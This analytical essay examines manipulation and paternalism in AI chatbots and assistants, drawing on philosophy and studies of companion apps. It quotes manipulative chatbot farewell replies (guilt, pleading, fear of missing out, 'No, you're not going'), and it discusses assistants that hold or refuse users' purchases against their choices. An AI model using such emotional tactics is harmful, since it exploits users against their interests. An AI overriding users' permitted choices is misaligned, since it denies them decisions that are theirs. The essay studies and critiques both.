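Philosophers distinguish coercion from manipulation roughly by whether an act changes a person's options or how the person decides. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". An assistant that stops a late-night purchase by falsely claiming that the user's bank card is frozen is manipulative, since the card still works but the lie changes how the user decides. A credible threat to tell a user's spouse about their drinking is coercive, because it removes the option of drinking in secret. Rational persuasion changes neither the options nor the way the user decides. It gives the user reasons, such as an alarm set for six, and leaves the user to weigh them.

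A good deal of influence is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and much of it is harmless. Graphic pictures of the harm caused by smoking influence smokers who learn nothing new from them. Wearing a suit to an interview can influence an employer, although it gives very little evidence of what the candidate will be like at work. Hardly anyone calls these manipulation, but people readily use the word for nagging, peer pressure, guilt trips and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on somebody else's). A useful definition of manipulation has to separate these two groups.

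### Three accounts and one guilt appeal

Guilt trips are a good test for definitions of manipulation because they usually happen openly. A user tells a companion chatbot that they are going to bed, and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The user can see that the message is meant to make them stay, but most people would still call it manipulative.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their cases include advertisements aimed at teenagers when they are vulnerable. A teenager can see the advertisement but can't tell that a system chose that moment to show it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three writers, adds that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people make decisions, and that the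 damage to autonomy goes deeper than any loss of money. The account also fits a surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation and so says that 90 per cent survive it, rather than that 10 per cent die.

The view that manipulation is hidden influence has trouble explaining guilt appeals, which are hard to miss. Its defenders could say that only the intention has to be hidden. A user who reads "I need you" may not think about the company's advertising income, so the message would still count as manipulation. But the company could print its motive underneath ("We show this because it keeps people chatting"), and the user could still feel bad enough to stay, even with nothing hidden. Defenders can also reply that open guilt appeals are objectionable pressure and not manipulation, but their definition then excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

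A second family of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal advertising as films portray it. The guilt appeal would not count, because a user who wonders whether it would be unkind to leave is reasoning. If the definition is loosened to include any influence that isn't rational, then showing people pictures of smokers' lungs and wearing a suit to an interview also count as manipulation.

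The better versions say that manipulation works through a person's reasoning and corrupts it. Robert Noggle defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should fit the situation. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Both versions can distinguish manipulative guilt appeals from legitimate ones. As far as anyone can tell, a companion chatbot does not suffer when a user goes to sleep, so guilt about abandoning it doesn't fit the situation. A friend who reminds you that you promised to drive them to hospital also makes you feel guilty, but that guilt is appropriate because you made a promise.

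Accounts that define manipulation as trickery have trouble explaining nagging. A parent who buys a phone to end a month of requests may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King therefore count some pressure as manipulation too. They describe a patient who isn't convinced about taking a drug and could refuse it, but gives in because the doctor would plainly be upset and refusing feels awkward. Many philosophers accept that manipulation can be trickery or pressure, which covers the familiar cases but leaves it unclear what the two have in common.

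Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. He calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Nothing has to be hidden, so a chatbot's guilt appeal to a user who wants to leave can qualify, and probably does, because the only reason given for staying is a need the chatbot doesn't have. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for disagreement. For example, a charity appeal with a photograph of one hungry child engages the reader's reflection a little, and people will disagree about whether that is enough. Sunstein accepts this vagueness and thinks manipulation can sometimes be justified. He nevertheless proposes a right against manipulation in a 2025 book, and applies it to AI, social pressure and sludge.

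Noggle's standards are the most practical of these for judging an assistant because they give us specific things to check: whether what it said was true, whether it drew attention to something relevant, and whether the user had reason to feel what it made them feel.

### The publicity test

A designer who can't settle the philosophy might explain the influence to the person it targets and see whether the explanation undermines it. In their 2008 book on nudges, Thaler and Sunstein borrowed a related principle from the philosopher John Rawls, that governments should not adopt a policy they would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. A shopping agent that holds orders passes the designer's test easily if it can say: "I hold orders placed after midnight for ten minutes because you send most of them back." A countdown clock on a shopping site fails if the honest explanation is that it restarts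 whenever the page reloads.

The test catches only influences that depend on secrecy. Nagging, for example, works on people who know they are being nagged. Similarly, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) argues that designs that draw on politeness or a feeling of rapport can influence people even when they know they are talking to a machine. The test can also rule out innocent conduct. Someone who calms a frightened passenger by asking about their holiday would spoil the effect by explaining why they asked.

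One difficulty is that "survive" can mean either that the influence still works after it is explained or that the person still accepts it. A guilt appeal could well keep working without being accepted, because people can resent a message and obey it anyway. Acceptance is the better standard, but a company that guesses at its users' reaction instead of asking them will tend to guess a favourable one.

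Deliberately choosing how to present a choice can be manipulative, even though every choice has to be presented in some form. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue otherwise, and their argument could also be used to excuse a manipulative AI system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to deliberately bump a rival out through the closing doors.

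### Dark patterns and the subscriber who cannot cancel

A dark pattern is an interface or conversational design that deceives, manipulates or obstructs users, usually for the provider's gain. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term for websites that trick people into doing things they otherwise would not. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey that found thousands of examples across about 11,000 shopping sites, and another that found dark patterns in 95 per cent of popular mobile apps. It also describes an experiment by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz in which mild dark patterns more than doubled the number of people who signed up for a dubious service. People often did not notice the mild patterns, but aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

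Five mechanisms account for many of the examples:

- Obstruction makes a task longer or harder than it has to be. Some services let people delete an account only from a desktop browser.
- Nagging repeats a request until agreeing is less trouble than refusing again. The companion app Replika keeps showing a banner that asks users to unlock its paid version.
- Shaming puts an insult into the option that the provider doesn't want chosen, as in "No, I like paying full price".
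- False urgency invents a deadline or a shortage. It is the opposite of a cooling-off period, because it takes away time that the buyer could have used to think.
- Hidden defaults make doing nothing count as agreement. Examples include boxes that are already ticked, and a setting that lets a chatbot company train its models on conversations unless the user finds it and turns it off.

The subscriber who must get through six screens to cancel faces obstruction, and present bias explains why six screens can be enough to delay the cancellation. Suppose cancelling today would save the subscriber 10 over the coming months, waiting a month would reduce that to 8, and each screen takes effort equivalent to 1. Present bias makes the subscriber count later savings and effort at half their value. With one screen, cancelling today feels worth 5 − 1 = 4 and cancelling next month feels worth (8 − 1) /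 2 = 3.5, so the subscriber cancels today. With six screens, cancelling today feels worth 5 − 6 = −1 and cancelling next month feels worth (8 − 6) / 2 = 1, so the subscriber puts it off. Without present bias, cancelling today would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 even with six screens.

The same six screens would do some good on the sign-up page. Signing up brings enjoyment now and payments later, so present bias makes people do it too readily, and a hurdle there would counteract that. The provider has instead put the hurdle at cancellation, where it adds to the bias, and left sign-up without one. This kind of obstruction protects the provider's income at the expense of the subscriber's considered preference, which beneficial friction is meant to serve. A single screen warning subscribers that they will lose their saved files at the end of the month would be different, because they may want to know that.

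The term "dark pattern" is useful partly because it covers designs that wear people down without manipulating or coercing them. The subscriber may understand exactly what the screens are for and how tedious they are, so the screens need not be manipulative. They aren't coercive either, since a few minutes of clicking is a small burden.

Definitions of dark patterns differ on whether the designer must intend to manipulate users. Luguri and Strahilevitz write of designers who "knowingly" confuse users. Shi and colleagues drop that condition for chatbots, whose replies come from training data and reward signals as well as deliberate choices. If training favours replies that people rate as helpful, for example, a model may learn to flatter them even though nobody intended it. Joshi and colleagues also judge from the user's perspective, though they note that differences between platforms show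 how much design still matters. Effect seems a better test than intent here, for the same reason it was for sludge. Some laws now forbid particular dark patterns, under narrower definitions.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

People often say when they are leaving a conversation, which gives a provider a chance to obstruct their exit that websites never had. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) began by measuring how often users say goodbye. They did so in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share rose above half in very long conversations.

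They then tested six companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then said it was leaving. Two coders read the replies and classed 59 per cent as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. They found none on Flourish, which a public benefit corporation owns. The widely quoted average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31 per cent. The gap between Flourish and PolyBuzz is the most informative result because it shows that a companion can be friendly without pressuring users to stay.

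The coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and De Freitas and colleagues tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie, sent a goodbye chosen from a short list, and received either a neutral farewell or a reply using one of the five tactics. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

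| Tactic | Reply tested | Share of manipulative replies in the six apps | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | – | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 60 |
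| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The headline claim that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14×" holds only for the number of messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.6 with the promise of one more thing. Time rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Part of the increase probably has an innocent cause, since almost anyone who is told "I want to say one more thing" would ask what it was, whereas "Take care" closes the conversation. The participants were also saying goodbye on instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how the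 replies affect someone who badly wants to sleep.

People who stayed didn't report enjoying the conversation more. When the chatbot promised one more thing, they stayed out of curiosity. Anger led people to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. Guilt explained none of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues had partly expected this, because people feel little obligation to an unfamiliar chatbot after 15 minutes. In 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and about 43 per cent were polite about it. One offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" just after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

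In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so users don't have to be attached to a companion for it to work. Guilt may need a longer relationship, and these experiments didn't measure its effect on people who have been talking to a companion for two years.

Pleading and restraint made people much more willing to quit, warn others, and say that the company deserved to be sued. The promise of one more thing had no significant effect on any of these, although people did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. It also kept people longest, so a company that tracked only cancellations would have no reason to drop it. However, people were reacting to an imaginary app, and real customers may complain but stay.

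De Freitas (2026), summarising the work for a Harvard webinar, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive a manipulative intention. This gives the publicity test some support, because a hook that relies on curiosity works less well once the user sees its purpose. Explaining the hook would therefore help protect people from the most effective of the five replies.

### Thirty-seven patterns, and what users notice

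The taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues, which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington, published in May 2026, is much broader. They collected dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games, robots and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The resulting 37 patterns fall into five areas:

- Data and memory exploitation, such as a Meta chatbot that promised to keep a user's secret although the company's staff may be able to read the conversation.
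- Informationally misleading design, such as a chatbot that poses as a therapist.
- Compromised autonomy for the sake of engagement, such as Replika's rewards for logging in every day of the week.
- False social and emotional connection, which includes flattery, pretended feelings and guilt.
- Incentivised and coercive monetisation, such as blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying users can open.

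One entry in the last area works like a threat, in which users must pay or lose something they already have, such as a companion's memory of them. Joshi and colleagues have not seen a chatbot do this and include it as a warning. They have seen exits like the one in the app Cute AI, which shows users a plea to stay and, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, offers two options, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

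After a long session, ChatGPT shows a message suggesting a break. Its "Keep chatting" option is a large black button, while the other option is plain text reading "This was helpful", which doesn't make clear that it is the way to stop. The message adds friction for the user's benefit but makes continuing the easiest choice. Users can still close the window, so it isn't a trap, but a company would soon notice and fix a checkout page designed this badly.

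The taxonomy lists possible harms but doesn't measure how common they are. Some of its labels are also applied very broadly. When a user wanted furniture advice, ChatGPT and Claude asked how big the room was, as an interior designer would. Joshi and colleagues classified this as "Privacy Zuckering", a term for getting people to share more than they meant to. Joshi and colleagues recognise that users may want some of these features, and they condemn only a few patterns outright, including agents that play on emotions. They recommend that, by default, chatbots never respond to goodbyes with simulated distress or guilt.

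Such a rule matters partly because users don't always spot manipulation themselves. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29. Each read 11 short scenarios with two replies, one of which contained a dark pattern, and said whether anything felt manipulative. On average they recognised about 7.5 of the 11 dark patterns, with scores from 2 to 11. Thirty-one participants noticed a chatbot that turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and the same number noticed unrequested product recommendations. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed padding, meaning answers far longer than the question needed. How much participants thought they knew about AI made no clear difference.

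Participants tended to notice a manipulative pattern when it broke an obvious rule, pushed a product or wasted their time, but to miss it when it seemed polite. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and the chatbot congratulates them on their courage, a reply one participant found "heart-warming". Others recognised a manipulative reply and still preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or fun. The sample was small and young. The interviewer had also just asked participants to look for manipulation, so people in ordinary conversations probably notice less. Warmth seems to lower people's guard, and assistants with good intentions can be warm too.

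### Guilt that sends the user to bed

A user who wanted to be in bed by midnight is still up at 2 a.m. when a companion chatbot writes, "It makes me sad to see you awake again. Please go to sleep, for me." The user feels a pang, logs off and sleeps. The message serves the user, but it uses the same emotional pressure as "Please don't leave, I need you!"

There is a serious case for allowing an AI system to guilt a user into going to bed. The user was giving too little weight to tomorrow's tiredness, and the guilt led them to the choice they would have made calmly. People do this for each other all the time, and a man whose wife guilts him into seeing a doctor may thank her for years. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically bad for them, so by her definition the bedtime message is at most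 a borderline case. Sunstein and others who regard some nudges as manipulative still think that a good enough result can justify them, and a night's sleep seems worth a moment's discomfort.

The case against begins with the difference between the wife and the chatbot. The wife really is worried, and her husband has reason to care about that. The chatbot's sadness is a line of text, so the user has done the right thing for a reason that doesn't exist. Renzo says this is one of two ways manipulation makes people fall short. The mistake can also affect later nights, because a user who has learned to go to bed to spare a chatbot's feelings has learned that its feelings count, and will be easier to keep awake when it says it is lonely. The company can switch between these messages at any time, and has a reason to switch to the second if it earns money from time spent in the app.

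The chatbot could instead write an honest message, such as "It's two o'clock, and yesterday you said you wanted to be asleep by twelve." Defenders of the guilt message would have a point if pretended sadness worked better than this reminder, but so far there is little evidence that it does. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, pleading kept people chatting for less time than any other tactic and made many of them want to quit. Those messages asked people to stay, so they are only a rough guide to messages that ask people to leave.

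The objections seem stronger for a message that a product sends to many people every night. A good end makes the manipulation less bad, and in an emergency may justify it. If a user who has been awake for two days is about to drive and has ignored every plain warning, few people would blame a chatbot for pretending to be upset. On an ordinary night, the chatbot could still appeal to guilt if the guilt is warranted. A user who promised to take their daughter swimming at eight has a real reason to feel bad about staying up, and the chatbot can mention the promise without pretending to be sad.

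## Whose preference counts: the argument over paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good without their agreement at the time. A stranger in a bookshop would be acting paternalistically if he took a novel out of a customer's hands and asked her to think for ten minutes before buying it. He wouldn't have threatened or deceived her, and the wait might even save her money, but she would still question his right to interfere. An AI system that holds a purchase or interrupts a conversation invites the same objection, even if it is honest about what it is doing.

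The case for intervening anyway has four premises:

1. The user's momentary choice departs from their considered preference.
2. The system can tell that it does.
3. The intervention moves the user closer to that preference, at an acceptable cost to everyone it touches.
4. Whoever runs the system has the standing and the incentives to do this.

The argument needs all four, and the stronger the intervention, the more firmly each must be established. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), two economists who criticise paternalism, point out in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* that closing off an option requires more knowledge than discouraging it. A fair chance of being right may justify telling a user the time, but not locking the user out.

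### Mill and the unsafe bridge

The best-known objection would block the argument for compulsion even if all four premises were true. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to protect other people. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He thought it was a good reason to argue or plead with people, but not to compel them or make them suffer if they refuse.

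Mill took a strict view of what designers now call friction. He thought a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to get differed from a ban "only in degree", because it stops poorer drinkers and penalises the rest for their tastes. He accepted a warning label on poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle. But he rejected requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate, which would always add expense and sometimes put the drug out of reach. By this reasoning, a chatbot may suggest a break, even an unwelcome one, but a delay meant to deter people is a small penalty. Mill was writing about society and the law, though, and a shopping agent that its user can switch off has far less power than either.

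One of John Stuart Mill's reasons for opposing paternalism was that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances much better than outsiders, who rely on general assumptions and may misapply them. He also expected that when the public interfered in purely personal conduct, it would usually do so wrongly and in the wrong place. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues in *Paternalism* that reasons like these, which concern what is likely to happen, can establish only a presumption against interfering, not an absolute ban.

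Mill described a case in which force is acceptable. An officer sees someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn them. The officer may seize the walker, because being free means doing what one wants, and the walker does not want to fall into the water. If the bridge is only risky, however, the walker has to judge whether the crossing is worth the risk, and the officer may warn them but not stop them. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from thinking properly.

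For software, the exception for absorption could apply so often that little of the rule remains. Many apps are designed to absorb their users, so a company could cite the absorption its own app caused as a reason to restrain them. Most of the choices in question are also more like crossing a risky bridge than a collapsing one. An expensive coat or a late night may be worth it, and only the user can say what they would give up for it.

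In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Grill (2010) changes the example to challenge Mill's principle. The walker is now calm, intelligent and well informed, but has made a small miscalculation about the bridge. We have studied the bridge more carefully and know that it will almost certainly fall. By the usual standards the choice to cross is highly voluntary, yet it would be monstrous to stand aside. Grill also rejects Mill's explanation, because someone who doesn't want to fall may still want to cross. A defender of Mill can reply that the walker is ignorant of the one fact that matters. The example still shows that a ban on helping people against their will can't be absolute, but it does little to justify software overriding users, because an assistant usually has time to warn them.

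### When a choice is voluntary enough

Joel Feinberg tried to make Mill's exceptions systematic in *Harm to Self* (1986). Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, sets out the book's central distinction between hard paternalism, which protects competent adults from the results of their voluntary choices, and soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are not voluntary enough. Feinberg opposed hard paternalism but accepted soft paternalism because he regarded nonvoluntary choices as "the genuine choices of no one at all".

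Feinberg held that a choice is perfectly voluntary only if the person is competent and free from coercion, manipulation, ignorance and distorting circumstances such as strong emotion or time pressure. Hardly anyone chooses under such conditions, so he required only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he set a higher standard when the possible harm was greater or harder to undo. A user who has drunk three glasses of wine can order a pizza, but a bank's assistant might reasonably wait until morning before moving the same user's pension.

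Feinberg's test doesn't take later regret into account. Arneson describes young people who take up smoking because it looks stylish, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. Their later regret doesn't make the choice less voluntary, so a soft paternalist can't use it as a reason to stop them. The four-premise argument allows more intervention here, because it counts what users want when they think calmly afterwards. If a user decides at midnight to finish a conversation and accept a miserable morning, the choice stands under Feinberg's test even if the user later regrets it.

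Feinberg accepted temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary, in an earlier essay quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who speaks only Japanese and is about to cross Mill's unsafe bridge. If nobody can explain the danger to him, a soft paternalist may hold him back by force, but has to let him go once he understands and still wants to cross. The need to check whether a choice is voluntary is the best justification for a short delay, because it doesn't require anybody to know what the person ought to want.

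### Children, drink, distress and addiction

Paternalism is easiest to justify when the user is a child. Mill excluded everyone below the age of majority from his principle, so an assistant may end a ten-year-old's conversation at bedtime but may only suggest that an adult stop. Teenagers are a harder case. Grill notes that young teenagers can be substantially autonomous and that adults still restrain them for their own good. This practice is hard to explain if a person's own good stops being a reason to restrain them once their choices are voluntary enough.

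Intoxication usually wears off, which favours waiting. If a drunk user wants to send an angry resignation letter, an assistant that keeps it as a draft until morning leaves the decision to the user, who will then be in a better state to make it. The user's drunkenness doesn't entitle the assistant to decide that they should keep the job.

Acute distress can make people choose badly, but it can also be the right response to what has happened. Someone who books an expensive flight at 2 a.m., in tears, may be trying to reach a dying parent. The purchase looks impulsive, but delaying it could make the user miss their last chance to say goodbye. When a distressed user talks of suicide, the possible harm is total and irreversible, so under Feinberg's test there must be much stronger evidence that the choice is voluntary before others stop intervening.

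Addiction is the most contested of these conditions. An addicted gambler may know the odds and be calm while placing the bet. Some gamblers hate their gambling and have repeatedly tried to stop, which is good evidence that the bet goes against their own wishes. Others have no wish to stop. To call their betting involuntary, we have to show that they couldn't have held back, and the number of bets they place doesn't show this. Even for those who want to stop, the problem may be confined to gambling, in which case it gives an assistant no reason to question their other choices.

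The threshold is disputed partly because Feinberg put many different defects on a single scale, and there is no agreed way to weigh tiredness against bad information. His sliding standard also reintroduces disputed judgements about harm. Anyone who thinks gambling is disastrous will demand more proof that a gambler is choosing freely, and so will conclude that more gamblers need protection. Arneson adds that some people have a settled, impetuous character and dislike careful deliberation, so a rash purchase may be entirely typical of them. Grill objects that any threshold produces strange jumps. If two users are almost equally drunk and face the same loss, but fall on either side of the threshold, the danger counts fully as a reason to step in for one and not at all for the other.

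Judgements of competence are also easy to abuse. Mill denied his principle to whole societies he considered backward, and wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them.

Feinberg opposed weighing autonomy against benefit above the threshold. Malm (2005) quotes him as saying that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept", so that even a trivial restriction is illegitimate however much good it does. Arneson calls such absolutism fanaticism, because a seat belt law interferes far less with people's control over their lives than a theocracy that dictates how they spend each day. Arneson's view seems more plausible, particularly for minor friction. But it makes the details of the four premises matter more, because it lets a large enough benefit justify overriding a voluntary choice.

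### Why the calm self should rule

Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", which makes the user's own view decisive. Sunstein (2017) defends this standard in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. He accepts that such nudges are paternalistic, but only about means, because they leave the ends to the user, as a navigation app does. One of his examples is Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. A text message from his doctor clearly helps him by his own standard. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets also meet the standard if they help Ted, who has long wished he could quit smoking, to do so.

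The standard gives less guidance in the case of Mary, who is content with whichever health plan her employer enrols her in, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with generous cover. Sunstein concedes that her own judgement can't be used to choose between them, and that whoever sets the default has to consider directly which plan would be better for her.

The economist Robert Sugden, replying to Sunstein, thinks that asking people after a nudge doesn't settle what is good for them either, because their judgement can change with the way the facts are presented. Sunstein also describes Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he might lose without it. Sugden imagines that, just before surgery, Thomas reads a medical website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused.

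Sugden develops this criticism at greater length with Infante and Lecouteux in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Behavioural economists often try to work out what people would choose if they had full information, perfect attention and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea on Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but no limits on his knowledge, reasoning or willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Logic alone doesn't determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment, so he may also take whichever is in front. In that case Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover. Infante and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to picture a perfectly rational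 agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

Even a clear inconsistency between choices doesn't show which one is wrong. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Nobody can say which price was the mistake. In *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, Whitman and Rizzo (2015) deny that inconsistency entitles a paternalist to pick one preference as the true one. A present-biased person, for example, could become consistent by being always patient or always impatient.

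A preference formed calmly may not deserve priority, because calm people make mistakes too. In one experiment, office workers choosing snacks for the following week were more likely to pick unhealthy ones in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, than after lunch. The workers who had just eaten may have planned more sensibly, or they may have forgotten what hunger is like. Similarly, a user who plans at noon to be asleep by midnight may not foresee how lonely the evening will be.

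Defenders of the calm self can reply that they need only some cases in which the user takes sides, not a perfectly rational agent inside every user. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy identical electricity at a higher price have made a mistake. Sugden also accepts the "as judged by themselves" standard for people who acknowledge a self-control problem, though he doubts there are many. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. Sugden objects that the question covered problems of any size and began with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge.

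He prefers to look at how many people ask for restraint. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers offered a button that locked them out of their accounts for a fixed period, and customers locked about 3,000 accounts, or one in 900, each week. The survey probably overstates the problem, while this figure probably understates it because people who wrongly expect to control themselves won't press the button. Still, the figure suggests that designers shouldn't assume most users secretly want to be stopped.

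Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes correcting people by a standard within their own outlook from correcting them by an outside one. If a user complains every week about staying up late and is glad on the mornings after an early night, their considered preference gives an assistant an internal standard. The assistant has no such standard if a user wants an early night when asked at noon, wants company at midnight, and defends both wishes. By intervening, it would be taking one side of a disagreement that the user hasn't settled.

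### How a system could tell

Rizzo and Whitman list what an intervener would have to know: what the person really prefers, how strong the bias is, what the person already does to control it, how different biases interact, and how all this varies between people. Many of these facts are hard to see from outside. A dieter who eats dessert every weekend may seem to keep failing, when the diet allows it. Biases can also offset each other. Present bias makes people put too little effort into a project, while overconfidence about its rewards makes them put in more, so correcting only the overconfidence could leave them doing less than they should.

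People err in opposite directions. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study in which 29 per cent of participants were biased towards the present in choices about money, while 37 per cent were biased towards the future. For food, 15 per cent were biased towards the present and 7 per cent towards the future. A hold on spending would push people who already postpone their pleasures too long to postpone them even longer.

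Rizzo and Whitman are writing about governments, which generally have to set one rule for everybody. An assistant that has talked with one person for two years can do better, because it can adapt to that person's habits. It has three main kinds of evidence, and each can mislead it:

- Clicks and purchases record momentary choices. If a system learns a user's wishes from them alone, it will conclude that someone who opens an app forty times a day wants to open it forty times a day.
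- Remarks in conversation come closer to considered preferences, but people exaggerate, joke and say what they think they ought to want. "I really must stop buying shoes" can be a plea for help or a cheerful confession.
- Stated goals are clearer still, but they go out of date, and people often set them in an unusually ambitious mood.

What a user does after a warning is also ambiguous. Rizzo and Whitman describe an experiment in which researchers explained to car buyers how much fuel they could save, and tested them to make sure they understood. The explanation made no significant difference to what they bought. The buyers may have cared more about legroom and acceleration, or some other bias may have influenced them. Similarly, a user who reads "You have been here for three hours" and carries on may want to stay or may be acting on a bias. If a company always assumes bias, it can never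 discover that it was wrong.

Even a fairly accurate system can intervene mostly in choices that users would not regret. Suppose users place 1,000 late-night orders and will regret 100 of them. A system that flags 80 per cent of the orders they will regret and 20 per cent of the others will flag 80 bad orders and 180 good ones, so 69 per cent of the orders it flags are not mistakes. If users would regret only 20 of the 1,000 orders, that share would rise to more than 92 per cent.

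Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let L be the average loss from a regretted order and c the burden of a ten-minute hold. If the hold makes half of the 80 regretful buyers cancel, it prevents a total loss of 40 × L. The other 220 people wait and then buy, so their total burden is 220 × c. The hold is worthwhile if L is more than 5.5 times c, and most people would accept several such waits to avoid wasting £100. Refusing the orders would stop all 80 bad ones, but it would also deprive 180 people of things they had good reason to buy. A prediction can therefore be accurate enough to justify a short delay but far too inaccurate to justify a refusal.

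### Users who were not making a mistake

Mill objected to limiting the number of pubs because it inconveniences everyone on account of the few who drink too much. The 180 people with good orders could make the same complaint about the hold. It does more good than harm overall, but a nurse who finishes work at midnight and shops sensibly at one in the morning has to wait every time. Errors that repeatedly affect the same people are harder to justify than errors spread across everyone.

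An assistant can reduce this unfairness in ways that a law on pubs can't, by letting people skip the hold and by no longer applying it to someone who always goes ahead and never returns anything. Both remedies work even if the system's first prediction about a person is wrong. If a designer leaves them out, that is evidence that the designer doesn't much mind burdening people who had good reason to go ahead.

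Users who were making a mistake may not gain much either. Rizzo and Whitman note that cutting down on sugary drinks doesn't reliably make people thinner, perhaps because they eat more of something else. Similarly, if a companion app sends someone away at 2 a.m., they can open another. Rizzo and Whitman also worry that outside control weakens self-control, and cite a study in which two weeks of practice improved it. This evidence is weak, because later attempts to replicate the willpower research behind such studies have often failed. Still, someone who relies on an assistant to stop them may never learn which situations to avoid.

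Holding an order can also harm people other than the user. A small shop may lose a sale, or a birthday present may arrive a day late. A designer who measures only the user's satisfaction will miss these harms, though they don't show that the hold is wrong.

### Who has the authority to step in

An intervention can be accurate and helpful but still come from the wrong source. A friend may tell someone that they drink too much, but the same remark from a wine merchant would be presumptuous at best. The more serious problem for an AI company is that it often profits from one of the two preferences it claims to judge between.

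Mill discussed such conflicts of interest. He thought people must be free to gamble and to advise others about gambling, but he did not settle whether society should ban gambling houses, whose keepers make their living by encouraging it. He did say that alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise violate liberty. A company that earns commission on sales has a similar interest when its assistant advises a user to buy, and it has a reason to let some impulsive purchases go undetected. Companies can also gain from limiting use. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra hour of conversation, so it saves money when its heaviest users log off.

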